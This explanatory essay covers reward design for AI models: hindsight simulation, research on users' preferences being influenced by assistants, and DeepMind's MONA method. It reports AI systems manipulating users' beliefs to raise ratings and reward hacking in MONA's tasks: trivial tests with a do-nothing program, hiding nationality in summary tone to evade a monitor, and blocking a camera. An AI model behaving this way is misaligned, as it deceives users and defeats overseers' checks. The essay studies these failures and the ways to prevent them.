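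A simulator can produce the repetitions for one tenant. It might generate 50 possible futures in which Ann sends her letter and 50 in which she sends an angry email, then show the rater how many of each ended with the money returned. The rater would compare totals, such as 40 successes against 30, instead of reacting to a single story. If the simulator uses the same events for both sets, as the simulated wholesaler did when it replayed a morning, a landlord's bankruptcy counts equally against both approaches and fewer repetitions are needed. However, the totals are only as accurate as the simulator, and 50 futures are usually too few to reveal a rare disaster. If advice had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing serious harm, none of the 50 would show that harm about 95% of the time.

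### Changing the person who gives the rating

Averaging removes luck, but it doesn't stop an assistant from raising its average by influencing the users who give the ratings. If a developer rewards an assistant for each job-seeker who says, six months later, that they are happy with the result, the assistant could earn that reward by writing better CVs. It could also earn it by convincing people that a poor job is a good one, persuading them to want less, or steering them towards employers who accept everyone. Training strengthens whichever of these habits raises the score. Cursor's coding model found two unwanted ways to raise its score when trained with a much shorter feedback loop.

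Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the same problem with a user called Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

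Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let them depend on a changing state of mind, θ, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as wants. The same event can then earn different rewards depending on which θ scores it. In their simplest example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. As he is now, Bob would score each exposure −100. Once he believes, he would score it 100. If doing nothing scores 0, three exposures in a row add up as follows:

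| Whose judgement scores the exposures | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob before the first one | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

A delayed rating is closest to the last row, because users judge the assistant by the preferences they have at the time of rating, which may have changed since the conversation. Carroll and colleagues say this objective gives an assistant "carte blanche" to influence people. They add that ordinary RLHF is similar, since raters judge a response after reading it. The incentive to influence users exists even without a long delay, but waiting longer gives the assistant more time to act on it.

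A longer wait can also expose harmful influence, as it did in Facebook's two-year experiment. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. They conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every bad incentive. Later ratings discourage influence that users come to regret, but they reward influence that leaves users content.

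Simulated outcomes can remove part of this incentive. Normally, the assistant's response affects the user's beliefs, actions and circumstances, and all three affect the later report. Hindsight simulation removes one of these influences if the simulator never sees the assistant's claims. But the rater who judges the simulated outcome has still read the response, which may have changed what the rater wants. This was unlikely in the mock shop because each customer's requirement was fixed in advance, but people seeking advice about a marriage or a career have no such fixed requirement.

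### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed keeping later outcomes out of the reward altogether. Their method, MONA, stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer, which may be a person or a model, scores each step by how useful it seems likely to be for the rest of the task. The assistant learns from that score but not from what happens later:

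ordinary reward for a step = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA reward for a step = r₁ + the overseer's forecast

Here r₁ is the immediate reward for the step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two steps, and γ is the discount factor. In ordinary training, an early step can earn credit for making a later reward easier to get, even if nobody understands the connection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. When the forecast replaces the later rewards, a step that sets up a later trick earns nothing for it unless the overseer approves of the step itself.

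The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three artificial tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic judge scored whether the tests were correct but not how much they covered, and the program's reward depended on passing those tests. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was writing one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower in training but higher on separate, high-quality tests, and this held across ten runs of each method.

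In the second task, the model summarised invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. In the researchers' data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Each decision scored 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training produced a higher score with almost no penalties, because the model learned to describe English applicants' finances more doubtfully than Welsh applicants' and to use that tone when deciding. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

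The third task was a small grid on which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. With MONA, it learned to push in a single box, as intended, when the forecasts were good. As the researchers made the forecasts noisier, the agent needed credit for more future steps to perform well, but when it got credit for too many, it blocked the camera again.

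The forecasts also have to be independent of results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then used that decision's score as the forecast. The summaries again began to signal nationality through their tone. The researchers cite this as a danger of hindsight feedback, including feedback from simulated outcomes.

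That objection is strong for some kinds of advice and weak for others. The fixed model read the assistant's text, which Liang and colleagues recommend preventing. Preventing this is easy in a shop, but a loan summary or career plan has no effect unless someone reads it. The loan task also rewarded decisions that the researchers considered unfair. Even a perfect simulation would have reproduced that fault, because it would have accurately predicted a bad measure of success.

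MONA doesn't solve the problem of false claims either. An agent can make a false statement about 8K resolution in a single step, and under MONA it still has an incentive to impress whoever makes the forecast. If the overseer knows no more than the shopper, the forecast is another foresight value. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and recommend combining MONA with better ways to check individual steps. Instead of a hurried rater, the forecaster could be a team of researchers or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, as long as it doesn't use the actual result of the step it is judging.

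### What the forecast costs

An assistant trained this way can learn only strategies whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so a system trained on their forecasts would probably never have learned it. MONA also scores lower on the training reward almost by definition, as it did in the programming task. The real loss depends on how good the forecasts are. The researchers prove that ideal forecasts lead to the best possible behaviour, but nobody can make ideal forecasts about careers or marriages.

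In the simulated wholesaler, training on a daily restocking score lowered the 90-day profit, which shows how costly a poor forecast can be. It also shows that judging each step sensibly on its own may not be enough when the steps interact, although the score was too crude to show what an expert forecaster could have achieved.

The choice between rewarding outcomes and rewarding forecasts depends largely on whether the assistant can tamper with the result. Outcomes make a good reward when the assistant can't influence the record, errors are visible and mistakes can be reversed, as with code that has to pass tests written by someone else. Forecasts are safer when an assistant takes many steps, can influence its own evaluation and could do serious harm before anyone notices. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers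 to monitor and correct. Agents have become far more capable since then, so that advice is less reliable now, though the evidence for MONA still comes from two-step tasks and a toy grid.

Long-term advice from an assistant falls between the two. The harm in any one conversation is usually small and the user can change course, which is a reason to use outcomes. But the user also rates those outcomes, and the assistant can influence the user's judgment in every conversation.

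### Forecasters that learn from outcomes

A developer doesn't have to choose one method for everything. Outcomes from earlier conversations can train a forecaster, which then scores new responses without seeing what happens to their users. For deposit advice, the process could work like this:

1. The developer randomly gives tenants different kinds of advice and records who gets their money back.
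2. A model learns to predict that result from the request and the response.
3. The developer fixes the forecaster and uses its predictions to reward a new assistant.
4. A new random sample of tenants shows whether the predictions still hold.

A particular tenant's later report never enters the new assistant's reward, so the assistant is not rewarded for changing it. But the forecaster is still a surrogate, and the assistant can learn to write in whatever way the forecaster overrates, which is why the fourth step matters.

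The choice of recorded outcome matters just as much. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality signal and correctly forecast a high score for the loan decision, which would reward the trick. Similarly, a forecaster trained on users' satisfaction would learn that flattery predicts satisfaction. A bank record showing that the landlord returned the deposit would be safer training data than the tenant's opinion of the assistant.

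Farquhar and colleagues also describe a way to combine the two methods, which counts real rewards for a set number of steps and uses a forecast for everything after that. For a CV, a developer might count interviews in the first six weeks and ask a forecaster about the following year. A longer period of real rewards should produce a more capable assistant but give it more opportunity to exploit those rewards. The researchers rank six ways of producing forecasts, from an overseer's own prediction to replaying the whole task in reality, which would turn MONA back into ordinary training. They leave finding the best balance in realistic settings to future work, and their experiments don't include a forecaster trained on real users' outcomes.

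### When the user stays content with a false belief

All of these methods need someone whose judgement counts as correct. If an assistant confirms a user's suspicion that a colleague is spying on them, the user may still believe it a month later, and in Anthropic's data such users tended to give high ratings. When the belief is about a fact, a developer doesn't have to rely on the user's rating. If the evidence shows the belief is false, an independent checker can count the confirmation as an error, however pleased the user is. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the checker can still mark the assistant down for claiming certainty.

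Wants are harder, because no fact shows whether Alice should value her health above her comfort. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and all of them have flaws. Judging by her original wishes would hold her to them even if she later changed her mind for good reasons, and it could make her miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, and an assistant that helps him pursue this leads him into a life he hates. Judging by Alice's final wishes would reward the assistant for changing them. The most cautious rule allows an assistant to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no assistant, and in several of their examples the assistant can follow it only by doing nothing.

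The same numbers can describe a harmful influence or a welcome one, so a developer can't tell which it is from the mathematics alone. Bob's scores would be the same if the assistant had introduced him to a kind of music he disliked at first and came to love. People also go to tutors and therapists because they want to be changed. A developer could at least ask users at the start what they hope to achieve and store the answer with their later rating. If Alice asked for help eating well and a year later praises an assistant that orders her fast food, the developer shouldn't treat her praise as a simple success, and should have someone read the conversations in between before using the rating in training.
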